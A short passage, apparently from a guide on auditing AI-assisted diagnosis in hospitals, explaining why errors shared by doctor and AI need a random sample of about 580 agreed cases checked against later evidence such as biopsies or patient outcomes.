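A sample would therefore be useful mainly for estimating how common shared errors are, which can't be done from an override log. In this example they make up about 16 per cent of agreed diagnoses. To estimate that share to within 3 percentage points, a hospital would need to check about 580 randomly chosen agreed cases. A second opinion alone isn't accurate enough, because a second doctor with the same blind spots as the first would miss most of the errors. Where possible, the hospital should compare the agreed diagnosis with evidence that neither the doctor nor the AI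 had at the time, such as a biopsy, a heart ultrasound or the patient's condition a month later.
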